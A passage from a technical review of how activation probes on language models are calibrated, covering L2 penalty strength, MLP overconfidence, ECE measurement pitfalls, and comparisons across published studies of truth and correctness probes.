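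SAPLMA's scores were already too high on another kind of text. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b generate 245 factual statements, of which 48.6% were true, and SAPLMA classified about 70% of them as true. A calibrated probe is most accurate with a threshold of 0.5, since statements that score above it are more often true than false. On held-out generated statements, the best thresholds averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer. For layer 28, moving the threshold to about 0.88 raised accuracy from 64% to 71%. Each threshold came from only about 74 statements, but the average was well above 0.5 for all five layers. If the logits were only too large, the best threshold would still be 0.5, so they must also be shifted upward.

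Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the network classifies any plausible sentence as true, and note that using a higher threshold to find confident statements would require calibration. Calibration doesn't matter for the way *LUMOS* (2026) uses a SAPLMA-type probe, because choosing the highest-scoring of four answers depends only on the order of the scores. It does matter in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), which uses SAPLMA's outputs directly as confidence scores when it compares methods.

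### Why a network's logits keep growing

The output layer of an MLP probe is a logistic regression on the values of the last hidden layer. Once the network classifies every training statement correctly, those values are separable, so the loss has no minimum without a penalty.

The weights in the hidden layers can grow at the same time. Without intercepts, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by c multiplies its logit by c^L, where L is the number of layers of weights. SAPLMA has four, including the output layer. In a version without intercepts, increasing every weight by 10% would multiply the logits by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, and raise a score of 0.88 to 0.95.

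Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out what happens once such a network fits its training set. Their analysis starts when the summed training loss falls below log 2, which guarantees that every example is classified correctly. In a network with L layers, the length of the full weight vector then grows like (log t)^(1/L) after t training steps. The logits scale with the L-th power of that length, so they grow roughly like log t for any number of layers, as in logistic regression.

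*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives a short version of the theorem, in which the loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights grows to infinity, and their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A linear probe has only one maximum-margin direction, but a network can have several directions that satisfy these conditions, so its result may depend on the random starting weights.

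Lyu and Li also trained networks on images of handwritten digits. They increased the step size as the loss fell, and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 epochs. A network with a loss this low gives the wrong digits a combined probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ on every training image, which is more certainty than any finite set of images could justify.

These theorems do not cover SAPLMA exactly, because it is trained with Adam. Intercepts are a smaller obstacle, since *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves similar results for networks that only approximately follow the c^L rule, under a stronger separability condition. The theorems also apply only after the network fits every training example, and SAPLMA stopped training before that point, at 86.4% training accuracy.

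Other MLP probes may produce more extreme scores. Bao and colleagues train a network with hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units "till convergence". If that network can fit its training set and has no regularization penalty, the solver's settings determine how extreme its scores become, as they do for a linear probe.

### Scores far from the training data

A ReLU network can also be extremely confident about activations unlike any it trained on. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the logit is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of activations into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, with one such function in each.

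Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an activation x outwards along the ray αx as α grows. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them. From there on the logit is

z(αx) = α(v·x) + c

where v and c are the weights and the constant of that region. Unless v·x is exactly zero, the logit tends to plus or minus infinity and the score to 1 or 0. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every starting point under a very mild condition on the network. Dividing the logit by a temperature only delays it, because a fixed fraction of an unbounded logit is still unbounded.

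Linear probes have the same property, since their logit also grows in proportion to α. But a linear probe uses one weight vector everywhere, learned from its training statements. A ReLU network may use a different v in a distant region with no training statements, so its confident answer there may have little to do with the pattern it learned.

The theorem concerns the limit of large α and gives no estimate of how far a realistic activation would have to be from the training data. Many networks also normalize activations, which limits this distance. Statements in a new format may still produce activations in regions that the training set hardly covered, where a high score is weak evidence.

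Some changes to the network limit its confidence. Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training set and train the network to give every class the same score on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that gets the highest score far from the training data. For a truth probe, this class would be a third answer besides "true" and "false". The tanh units in the network of Bao and colleagues also limit confidence. Their outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so the logit cannot exceed the sum of the output weights' absolute values plus the intercept. With 64 output weights of size 0.1 and no intercept, the limit is 6.4, which still allows a score of 0.998.

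## Experiments that vary the penalty on fixed representations

In theory, strengthening the L2 penalty turns an overconfident probe into an underconfident one, often with little change in accuracy. The most direct test so far uses image models, not language models. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained logistic probes to classify small images of tissue, for example as tumour or normal, using embeddings from eight image models, seven of them trained on pathology images. Like a language model's activations, these embeddings are vectors that stay fixed while the probe trains.

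### Mostly underconfident probes at C = 1

Koyun scaled every embedding to length 1 and fitted every probe with scikit-learn's default of C = 1. The experiment covered 288 combinations of model, dataset and label budget, with six datasets and six budgets from 1% to 100% of the training labels. Koyun then fitted a temperature for each probe on separate validation images. A temperature below 1 enlarges the logits, so a probe that needed one had scores too close to the middle. By this test, 252 of the 288 probes were underconfident (189 of the 192 with more than two classes and 63 of the 96 with two).

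The errors were large on SPIDER-Breast, a dataset with 18 classes of breast tissue. With 1% of the labels, the fitted temperatures were between 0.28 and 0.40, so the logits were about 2.5 to 3.6 times too small. For one model, applying the temperature lowered the ECE from 0.465 to 0.020, so nearly all of that probe's calibration error came from the scale of its logits.

Koyun attributes the underconfidence to strong regularization. Setting C = 1 penalizes the probe much more strongly when the vectors have length 1 than when they are standardized. If scale were the only difference, C = 1 on length-1 embeddings with 1,536 entries would be about as strong as C = 0.00065 on standardized ones.

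The number of labels, n, also affects the penalty, because λ = 1/(C n). Koyun's training sets ranged from 7 to 262,144 images, so λ ranged from 0.14 to 0.000004. Overconfidence appeared mainly on PCam, the largest dataset, once the probe had at least a quarter of the labels. This fits the theory, but λ alone does not determine whether a probe is overconfident. The nine-class dataset CRC, with all its labels, had almost the same λ as PCam with a quarter of its labels, yet at least five of the eight CRC probes were underconfident. Several models reached an AUROC of 1.000 on CRC, so scores very close to 0 or 1 would have been correct.

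The smallest training sets show the effect of a very strong penalty. With 18 training images from the two-class dataset MHIST, every model's probe put more than 99% of the test images in one class. Suppose the two class means are 0.3 apart and 70% of the training images belong to one class. The approximation for strong penalties then gives a logit of only about 0.2 at either class mean before adding the intercept, which is about 0.85 in favour of the larger class. The probe therefore almost never predicts the smaller class, though its ranking of the images can still carry information.

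MHIST probes trained with 1% or 5% of the labels were also among the few with fitted temperatures above 1. A direction learned from 18 images is probably so inaccurate that the probe is overconfident even when its weight vector has a very small norm.

### Five values of C

On three of the datasets, Koyun refitted the probes at C = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of the eight models at each C with their ranking at C = 1. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.82 for AUROC but 0.02 for raw ECE, so the models' calibration ranking at C = 1 was almost no help in predicting their ranking at another C.

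Koyun also checked whether the models with the best AUROC had the lowest ECE. In the table, a positive correlation means that they tended to.

| C | Correlation with 1% of labels | Correlation with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The sign in the last column probably changes because the penalty gives the probes similar average confidence even when their accuracies differ. Suppose one model's probe is 90% accurate and another's is 70% accurate. Under a strong penalty, both might have an average confidence of 0.5, which gives calibration gaps of 0.4 and 0.2, so the more accurate probe looks worse calibrated. Under a weak penalty, both might have an average confidence of 0.99, which gives gaps of 0.09 and 0.29 and reverses the order. The column for 1% of labels is less regular, perhaps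 because those probes had only 7 to 33 training images.

The same problem can affect truth probes. If a researcher fits a probe at every layer with the same C and compares raw ECEs, the choice of C may determine which layer looks best calibrated. Koyun summarizes this sweep with rankings, and the rankings don't show which C gave the lowest ECE.

A further sweep tested the probes on a task they had not been trained on. The clearest case is a probe trained to classify colorectal polyps in MHIST and tested on lymph-node tumours in PCam. Transfer failed, with one large model's AUROC at 0.487, slightly worse than chance. For four large models with probes trained on all the MHIST labels, the ECE on PCam rose from 0.22–0.25 at C = 0.01 to 0.44–0.50 at C = 100. At C = 0.01, the probes put every PCam image in one class, so their ECE mostly reflects the difference in class proportions between the datasets.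 With a weaker penalty, the probes became confident about distinctions that did not carry over to PCam. A weakly penalized truth probe could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar kind of statement.

### When a strong penalty makes ECE look good

A sweep over λ can also produce a misleadingly low ECE. In the invented test set of 1,000 statements from the start, dividing the calibrated probe's weights by 50 changes the four groups' scores to 0.4925, 0.4975, 0.5025 and 0.5075, although the share of true statements ranges from 18% to 82% across the groups. With 15 bins of equal width, all four scores fall into the middle bin, which runs from 0.467 to 0.533. The average score in that bin is 0.5 and half of its statements are true, so the ECE is zero.

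Binning by confidence in the favoured answer gives a very different ECE of 0.215, because the average confidence is 0.505 and the accuracy is 72%. Bao and colleagues sort a truth probe's scores and split them into ten bins with equal numbers of scores, which would also give 0.215 here. For two-class datasets, Koyun groups the probability of the positive class into 15 equal-width bins, a method that can give an ECE of zero.

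The Brier score is less misleading, at 0.247 for the shortened probe and 0.192 for the calibrated one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* prefers the Brier score to ECE as a single summary for a similar reason: a probe near chance can easily have a low ECE. Choosing λ by ECE alone might therefore select a probe that gives every statement nearly the same score.

### Tuning the penalty on language models

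Several studies vary the penalty on probes trained on language model activations, but they measure accuracy, AUROC or the direction of the weights, not calibration. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes at every layer of six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their six datasets, Cities and CounterFact, concern factual truth, while others concern sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm.

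They first used a linear support vector machine, another classifier that looks for a dividing hyperplane, to test whether the standardized training activations were linearly separable.

| Dataset | Layers separated, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 |
| Cities | 26 |
| STSA (sentiment) | 26 |
| HateXplain | 26 |
| Common | 24 |
| CounterFact | 22 |

The program separated 152 of the 168 training sets. Gao and colleagues treat this result with caution because some runs did not converge. But perfect training accuracy proves that a set is separable, so unpenalized logistic regression has no finite optimum on at least 152 of the sets.

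The main experiment tested 100 values of λ for each probe and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. These values corresponded to scikit-learn's C from 0.0001 to 100. Compared with a fixed C = 1, tuning raised test accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on average over layers and by 3.08 points at the best layer. The gains varied widely between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy over layers rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HateXplain but only from 93.7% to 94.4% on Cities. At the best layer, no model's accuracy on Cities changed by more than 0.4 points, and it fell slightly for three of the six models.

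On Cities, then, accuracy is little help in choosing λ, and the rule for breaking ties can matter. The published algorithm starts with the strongest penalty and switches only if a weaker one is strictly more accurate, so it breaks ties in favour of softer scores. Searching in the opposite order would break them in favour of sharper scores with the same validation accuracy.

The difference could be large. In the earlier example with 1,000 standardized activations of 4,096 entries, where truth accounts for 1% of the squared length, a probe trained with C = 0.0001 gives a true statement a score of 0.74 and one trained with C = 100 gives it 0.999997, though both classify every statement correctly.

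The length of the probe's weight vector also affects how far Gao and colleagues move a language model's activations when they use the probe to change its behaviour. They add a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations until the probe's score reaches 0.9999, a logit of about 9.2. Starting from a logit of 0, the activations have to move by 4.6 if the weight vector has length 2 and by 18.4 if it has length 0.5. A stronger penalty shortens the weight vector, so it leads to a larger intervention even if the direction is identical.

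### Effects on ranking and direction

Gao and colleagues also tested how stable the probe's direction was. They removed a random 20% of the training and validation data, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. The typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with C = 1. Tuning the penalty gave more stable directions in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

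Stability matters for calibration because a probe with a less accurate direction should give less extreme scores. In the idealized theory of Gao and colleagues, the cosine between two probes trained on independent data is the square of each probe's cosine with the true direction. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.81 between probes would then correspond to errors of about 18 and 26 degrees, respectively. The real errors are probably larger, because the refitted probes shared most of their training data.

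In two other studies, strong penalties improved the ranking. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to tell factual responses from hallucinated ones, using responses from existing datasets rather than the model's own. In a sweep on Qwen2.5-7B with standardized activations, C = 0.001 gave the best AUROC on all three datasets. Across three instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the average AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957.

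The benefit over no penalty is less clear. Lee and colleagues give an average AUROC of 0.952 for the penalized probe on three base models, but their tables list both 0.928 and 0.950 for the unpenalized probe, so the gain could be 0.024 or only 0.002.

Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, used activation probes to predict whether an AI agent's next command would help or harm a computer network, not whether a statement was true. They tried seven values of C from 0.05 (the strongest penalty) to 4. For predicting harm within three turns, the AUROC of the probe on last-layer activations was about 0.77 at C = 0.05 and 0.75 at C = 4. The strongest penalty was also best for the other three targets, so the best C may be below 0.05.

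If the penalty at C = 1 is too weak for the best ranking, it is probably also too weak for calibration. Neither study tested this, and in theory the best penalty for ranking can differ from the best penalty for calibration.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the penalty can change a truth probe that remains accurate. They trained a logistic probe on activations from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it read factual statements while instructed to answer deceptively. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 whether they set C to 0.01, 0.1 or 1 or removed the penalty.

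They also described the activations in terms of 16,384 features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features. They compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each penalized probe with the top 30 in the unpenalized probe. The reported overlaps correspond to 23 shared features at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and 4 at C = 0.01.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features a logistic probe relies on are not well defined until the penalty is set. For their main analysis, they use a different truth direction that has no penalty to set. The feature overlap may exaggerate how far the direction turned, because a small rotation can reorder many features with similar weights. The accuracies also come from the training data, where even a probe that has learned only noise can do well. They do show that near-perfect training accuracy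 does not determine the penalty or which features get the most weight.

### Truth probes with a measured calibration error

No truth-probe study found so far reports ECE or Brier score for a range of penalties. The nearest evidence comes from studies that measure calibration without varying the penalty. Bao and colleagues report both measures for truth probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does so for probes on medical statements in several writing styles. Raw ECE averaged 0.341 across 16 combinations of language model and style, although the probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones.

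A penalty that was too weak could have caused part of that error, but probably not all of it. For one language model, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The scores must therefore have shifted between styles, as SAPLMA's did on generated statements, and changing λ would not reliably correct that shift.

### Published penalties on one scale

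Dividing λ by the average squared length of the activations puts penalties from different studies on one scale. The last column of the next table applies each penalty to the earlier example, in which truth accounts for 1% of the squared length. This column shows how strong the penalties are but does not predict the scores in the studies.

One row comes from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which trains probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. The probes use λ = 10 on standardized activations, a value taken from earlier work on deception probes. The strength of this penalty depends on whether it is added to the summed loss, as in scikit-learn, or to the average loss.

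| Setting | Training examples | C | λ / squared length | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyun, MHIST, 1% of labels | 18 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.52 |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy, if average loss | 2,736 | 0.00004 | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| Koyun, MHIST, all labels | 1,849 | 1 | 0.00054 | 0.89 |
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 3,308 | 0.001 | 0.000074 | 0.973 |
| Koyun, PCam, all labels | 262,144 | 1 | 0.0000038 | 0.998 |
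| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy, if summed loss | 2,736 | 0.1 | 0.00000089 | 0.9993 |
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA, comparison | 3,308 | 1 | 0.000000074 | 0.99993 |

The rows for language models assume activations with 4,096 entries. Koyun's penalty on the full MHIST dataset (C = 1) is about seven times as strong as Lee and colleagues' (C = 0.001), although comparing C alone would make theirs look a thousand times stronger. The language model probes with C = 1 have the weakest penalty in the table, so Koyun's finding of underconfidence at C = 1 does not apply to them.

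The two readings of Bajwa and Poesio's λ = 10 differ by a factor of 2,736. Their solver settings look like scikit-learn's, which suggests that they used the summed loss, with C = 0.1. The ambiguity has no direct effect on their main detection results, which they report as AUROC, but it would matter to anyone who reused the scores as probabilities.

Other published settings do not fit into the table. Tiwari and colleagues found that the code released with a 2025 study of truth representations under deceptive instructions fits its logistic probe with no penalty. Poulis and colleagues give their weight decay and dataset sizes, but they centre the activations without rescaling them, so the table would also need the activations' average squared length.

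*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) fits correctness probes on standardized activations with scikit-learn and C = 1, but its printed formula doesn't match scikit-learn's penalty. The formula adds ‖W‖²/(2C) to the average loss, where W contains the probe's weights, which would mean λ = 1. With 1,000 training examples, scikit-learn's λ would be 0.001. In the example, a probe trained with the printed formula would give a true statement a score of about 0.94, while one trained with scikit-learn would give it 0.9998.

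## Experiments that compare probe families on the same activations

Experiments that fit several types of probe to the same activations have had mixed results on how much the type affects calibration. In one comparison, small neural networks had two to four times the expected calibration error (ECE) of logistic regression. In two others, neural networks and linear probes did about equally well. All three used correctness probes, so they are indirect evidence about truth probes.

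### Neural networks with a very high ECE

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares four types of probe on activations from five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In each of three domains (factual recall, logic and mathematics), the study used 600 examples to train the probes and 400 to test them. The activations came from the last token of a prompt that asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct. Before training the probes, the study standardized the activations and used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce them to the 128 directions in which they varied most.

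Logistic and ridge regression used scikit-learn's default settings. Ridge regression fits the 0/1 labels by least squares with an L2 penalty and has no sigmoid. The table gives the average ECE over the five models for probes trained on activations taken after the answer. The last row is an estimate of how often a linear probe misclassifies an answer.

| Probe | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
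| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |
| Estimated error rate of a linear probe | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The order was similar for activations taken before the answer. Logistic regression had an ECE of 0.156 to 0.275, and the MLPs had 0.354 to 0.461.

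ECE doesn't show whether a probe is overconfident or underconfident, but values this large leave few possibilities. An overconfident probe's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because its confidence can't exceed 1. If the probe is underconfident, the limit is its accuracy minus 0.5, because its confidence in the favoured answer is never below 0.5. An MLP with an ECE of 0.481 whose calibration errors all go in one direction is therefore either overconfident and wrong on at least 48% of answers, or underconfident and right on at least 98%.

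The MLPs were almost certainly overconfident, because an accuracy of 98% isn't plausible here. In the study's main experiments, linear probes on the same kind of activations had AUROCs of 0.756, 0.722 and 0.668 in the three domains. If the logits of right and wrong answers follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, these values correspond to accuracies of about 69%, 66% and 62%, which give the error rates in the last row.

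Besides being overconfident, the MLPs probably classified answers less accurately than the linear probes, since all six of their ECEs are above the estimated error rate of a linear probe in the same domain. Rescaling the MLPs' logits wouldn't improve their accuracy.

The study attributes this to the MLPs overfitting the small training sets. This is plausible, because even an MLP with 128 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units has 8,321 weights and intercepts, while a linear probe has 129. PCA also restricts the linear probe much more than the MLP. By the threshold of Candès and Sur, a hyperplane in 128 dimensions can separate only about 370 examples when the best possible accuracy is 78%, and fewer when it is lower. The 600 training examples were therefore almost certainly not linearly separable, so logistic regression had a finite optimum even without a penalty. A large enough MLP could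 still fit every label and then keep increasing its logits.

The paper doesn't give the MLPs' width, regularization penalty or stopping rule, so a stronger penalty or earlier stopping might have removed much of the difference. The comparison shows that these MLPs were poorly calibrated, but not that all MLP probes must be.

### Two comparisons with little difference

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied when a system should use a human's answer instead of an AI model's. As one measure of the model's confidence, they trained a linear probe and an MLP to predict whether Qwen3.5-9B's answer was correct. Both used the activation at the last token of the answer, halfway through the model's layers. The MLP had two hidden layers with 256 and 64 units.

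The MLP had a raw ECE of 0.125, the lowest of the six confidence measures tested, compared with 0.141 for the linear probe. The linear probe had the better Brier score, at 0.198 compared with 0.202. The rankings probably differ because the MLP's scores were slightly better calibrated but carried less information about which answers were right. Platt scaling, which corrects much of the calibration error, increased the linear probe's advantage in Brier score from 0.004 to 0.012.

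Both differences between the raw probes are small. On a test set of 500 answers, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.016 in ECE. Combining several datasets can also hide errors in opposite directions. For example, Shi and colleagues measured the model's confidence by how often five sampled answers agreed. The ECE of this measure was 0.181 over the combined datasets but averaged 0.251 when computed separately for each dataset. Some of that increase is due to chance, because each dataset has fewer answers per bin.

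In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tried two-layer MLPs and found that they performed no differently from linear probes. The paper gives no separate figures for the MLPs, so small differences could still exist, but the researchers would probably have noticed an ECE several times higher than the linear probes'.

Yang and colleagues trained their probes for a different task, predicting the model's expected accuracy on each question. A language model that samples its answers can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so they estimated its expected accuracy on each test question from 100 sampled answers. The probes had access only to the question, so they couldn't use information about a particular answer.

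The linear probes were well calibrated on most datasets. The next table gives the range of their ECE over three language models. It leaves out a set of factual questions that the models answered correctly only 2 to 4% of the time.

| Dataset | Training questions | Models' average accuracy | ECE of linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | 83–96% | 0.015–0.046 |
| TriviaQA | 7,473 | 49–65% | 0.028–0.031 |
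| GSM8K | 7,473 | 93–96% | 0.008–0.032 |
| MMLU | 1,531 | 70–84% | 0.016–0.050 |
| AIME | 918 | 21–69% | 0.053–0.112 |
| GPQA | 348 | 44–67% | 0.065–0.146 |

A low ECE is easy to get on GSM8K, where a probe that always outputs 0.95 would be nearly calibrated. TriviaQA is a better test because the models' average accuracy was closer to 50% and the probes ranked the questions fairly well.

### Sample size, dimension and labels

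The simplest explanation for Yang and colleagues' better results would be more training data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tests this directly for linear probes. When the number of training examples rose from 25 to 500, the average ECE of the after-answer probes fell from 0.245 to 0.167, with a decrease for all five models. The table above shows the same pattern, with the highest ECEs on the two smallest training sets. However, the AIME and GPQA test sets contain only 90 and 198 questions, and the AIME test questions also come from later years than the training questions.

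The ratio of dimension to sample size (d/n) doesn't explain the results. The probes in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* had d/n = 0.21 after PCA. The TriviaQA probes of Yang and colleagues had d/n = 0.55 for the two models with 4,096-dimensional activations. Under the theory of unpenalized logistic regression, calibration should be worse at 0.55, but the probes at that ratio had an ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.104 for the factual probes at 0.21.

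Some of this gap comes from the measurement. With 400 test answers in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. Yang and colleagues compared their scores with averages over 100 sampled answers, which vary much less than single 0/1 labels.

Their training labels also differ in a way that directly affects confidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, so that the label is 0.7. The log loss on this question is then

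−0.7 log(score) − 0.3 log(1 − score)

For a label of 0.7, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at a score of 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 2.07 at a score of 0.999. A probe that fits fractional labels perfectly therefore has finite logits, whereas with a 0/1 label, a larger logit in the label's direction always lowers the loss. This applies to MLPs as well as linear probes, which may be one reason why Yang and colleagues found no difference between them. Using these labels only partly prevents extreme logits, because questions that a model always or never answers correctly still have labels of 1 or 0.

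*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* provides some evidence that softer labels improve calibration. The study compares two ridge regressions trained on activations from before the answer, one with 0/1 labels and the other with the scores of a probe that used activations from after the answer. The regression trained on probe scores had a much lower ECE.

| Ridge regression trained on | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
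|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 correctness labels | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| Scores of the after-answer probe | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |

A correct answer that had only a 60% chance of being right gets a label of 1, which is 0.4 too high. The after-answer probe's score may be much closer to 60%, so training on it would add less random error to the weights. But that probe also has information that the earlier activations may lack, so softer labels may not be the only cause of the improvement.

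The MLPs didn't benefit in the same way, and their ECE was still between 0.337 and 0.542 when they learned from the after-answer probe's scores. Overconfidence alone can't easily explain the highest value, because even a completely certain probe would have to be wrong on 54% of answers to reach it. This makes it more likely that there was a problem in how the study trained or scored the MLPs, but the published details aren't enough to identify one.

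Tuning is another difference. Yang and colleagues used validation data to choose their linear probes' learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay and other settings. The selected learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01. Since every probe trained for 100 epochs, a lower learning rate should in theory limit confidence much as early stopping does. If they tuned the MLPs with similar care, that alone might have limited the size of the MLPs' logits.

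The available data support an effect of sample size and are consistent with an effect of softer labels, but they can't separate either effect from that of the training recipe. None of the three studies reports a direct test, which would train MLPs and linear probes on the same activations and labels, with several penalties and stopping times for each.

### Raw linear probes with low calibration error

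An LLM judge is a language model that compares two answers and decides which is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. They minimized the Brier score instead of the log loss and used validation data to choose the layer. The judges first wrote out their reasoning and any uncertainty, so the probes could also use that information.

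The data consisted of 12,700 pairs of answers with an objectively correct choice and 10,200 pairs that people had compared. Across six judges, the probes' ECE on held-out pairs was 0.018 to 0.075 for objective correctness and 0.039 to 0.093 for human preferences. The judges' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.074 to 0.213 for objective correctness. The probes were less well calibrated on another judge, GPT-OSS-20B, with an ECE of 0.119 for correctness and 0.171 for preferences.

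Radharapu and colleagues also tried log loss and focal loss, a variant of log loss that gives less weight to examples the probe already classifies confidently. They found that the Brier score gave the best calibration. How could the choice of loss help? Consider again one true statement at +1 and one false statement at −1, with a single weight w. With a sigmoid, the average squared error is (1 − σ(w))², and gradient flow changes the weight at the rate

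dw/dt = 2σ(w)(1 − σ(w))²

Once the score is close to 1, this rate is much smaller than the one for log loss.

| Training time t | Score with log loss | Score with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.944 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.995 |

With the Brier score, the odds in favour of "true" grow in proportion to √t instead of t, so the weights grow more slowly on separable data but don't stop growing. Radharapu and colleagues call their probe a linear regression model, so it may have had no sigmoid. In that case, the squared error would be lowest when the outputs for the training examples were exactly 0 and 1, and pushing them further apart would increase it.

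The raw probes on the two 70-billion-parameter judges had an ECE of only 0.025 and 0.018 for correctness, probably because something in the loss or the training procedure limited their confidence. In theory, noisy labels and ample data could also explain good calibration when n is much larger than d. But Llama models of this size have activations with 8,192 entries, so a hyperplane could probably separate 12,700 of these activations under almost any labelling.

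The correctness probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* and the factual after-answer probes in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* had almost the same AUROC, but the first had a raw ECE of 0.044 and the second an ECE of 0.104. The similar AUROCs imply that both sets of labels were about equally hard to predict from the activations. Noisy labels may help explain why neither ECE is very high, but they can't explain the difference between them.

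Good raw calibration also depends on the test data resembling the training data. Radharapu and colleagues describe their probes' scores as too conservative on RewardBench, a dataset on which the judges were more accurate than on the training data. The probes' ECE rose to between 0.067 and 0.190 for the six judges, while the judges' stated confidence, which was usually too high on other datasets, had an ECE of at most 0.078. On JudgeBench, a harder dataset, the probes had ECEs of 0.048 to 0.135 and were better calibrated than stated confidence for all six judges.

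Yang and colleagues found a more extreme failure. The model gpt-oss-20b answered 96% of the grade-school mathematics questions in GSM8K correctly but only 4% of the factual questions in SimpleQA. A probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA, and one trained on SimpleQA had 0.85 on GSM8K. Always predicting the model's average accuracy on the training set would give a Brier score of at least 0.84 in either direction. On the other dataset, both probes apparently still gave scores close to the model's accuracy on their training questions. On new questions from their own datasets, the two probes had ECEs of only 0.032 and 0.056.

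A truth probe could fail in the same way if the share of true statements differs between its training set and the data it is used on. Most template datasets are balanced, which makes this problem easy to overlook. They are also easier to classify than the datasets above. On simple statements about cities, a good probe classifies nearly every statement correctly, so scores close to 0 or 1 may be right. Evidence from noisy correctness labels can't show how confident such a probe should be.

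### Scores from distances to two class means

The evidence on class means is more directly about truth probes, but it concerns ranking more than calibration. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models questions paired with correct or incorrect answers and trained probes to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The questions came mostly from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Since the researchers supplied the answers, the labels didn't depend on what each model would have said.

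One experiment used partial least squares, which finds the directions most closely related to the labels, to reduce the activations to a few dimensions. It then classified each new answer by which class's mean activation was closer. For nine models, this rule and several more complex ones had AUROCs within 0.02 of a linear probe's. Without the reduction, the difference between the class means still gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91.

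With few labels, the distance rule worked at least as well as logistic regression. On Qwen2-7B, the two were within half a percentage point of each other with up to 100 labels. With 400 labels, the distance rule had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression. Cho and colleagues conclude that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their means, so methods that also model the covariance gain little.

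To turn the distances into a confidence score, they use the formula

score = exp(−‖x − μ₊‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ₊‖) + exp(−‖x − μ₋‖))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. This is the sigmoid of a simple logit:

z = ‖x − μ₋‖ − ‖x − μ₊‖

The formula has no parameter for the scale of the distances, so doubling every activation doubles the logit. By the triangle inequality, the logit can't exceed the distance between the two means. If the means are 1 apart, no answer can get a probability above 0.73, however clearly it belongs to one class.

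The number of dimensions also matters. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which activations have 4,096 dimensions and truth accounts for 1% of the squared length. It gives the score for a typical true statement when the class means are exact.

| Activations | Distances in all 4,096 dimensions | Distances along the truth direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | 0.505 | 0.55 |
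| Raw, entries with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Standardized | 0.78 | 0.999997 |
| Raw, entries with standard deviation 3 | 0.98 | within 10⁻¹⁶ of 1 |

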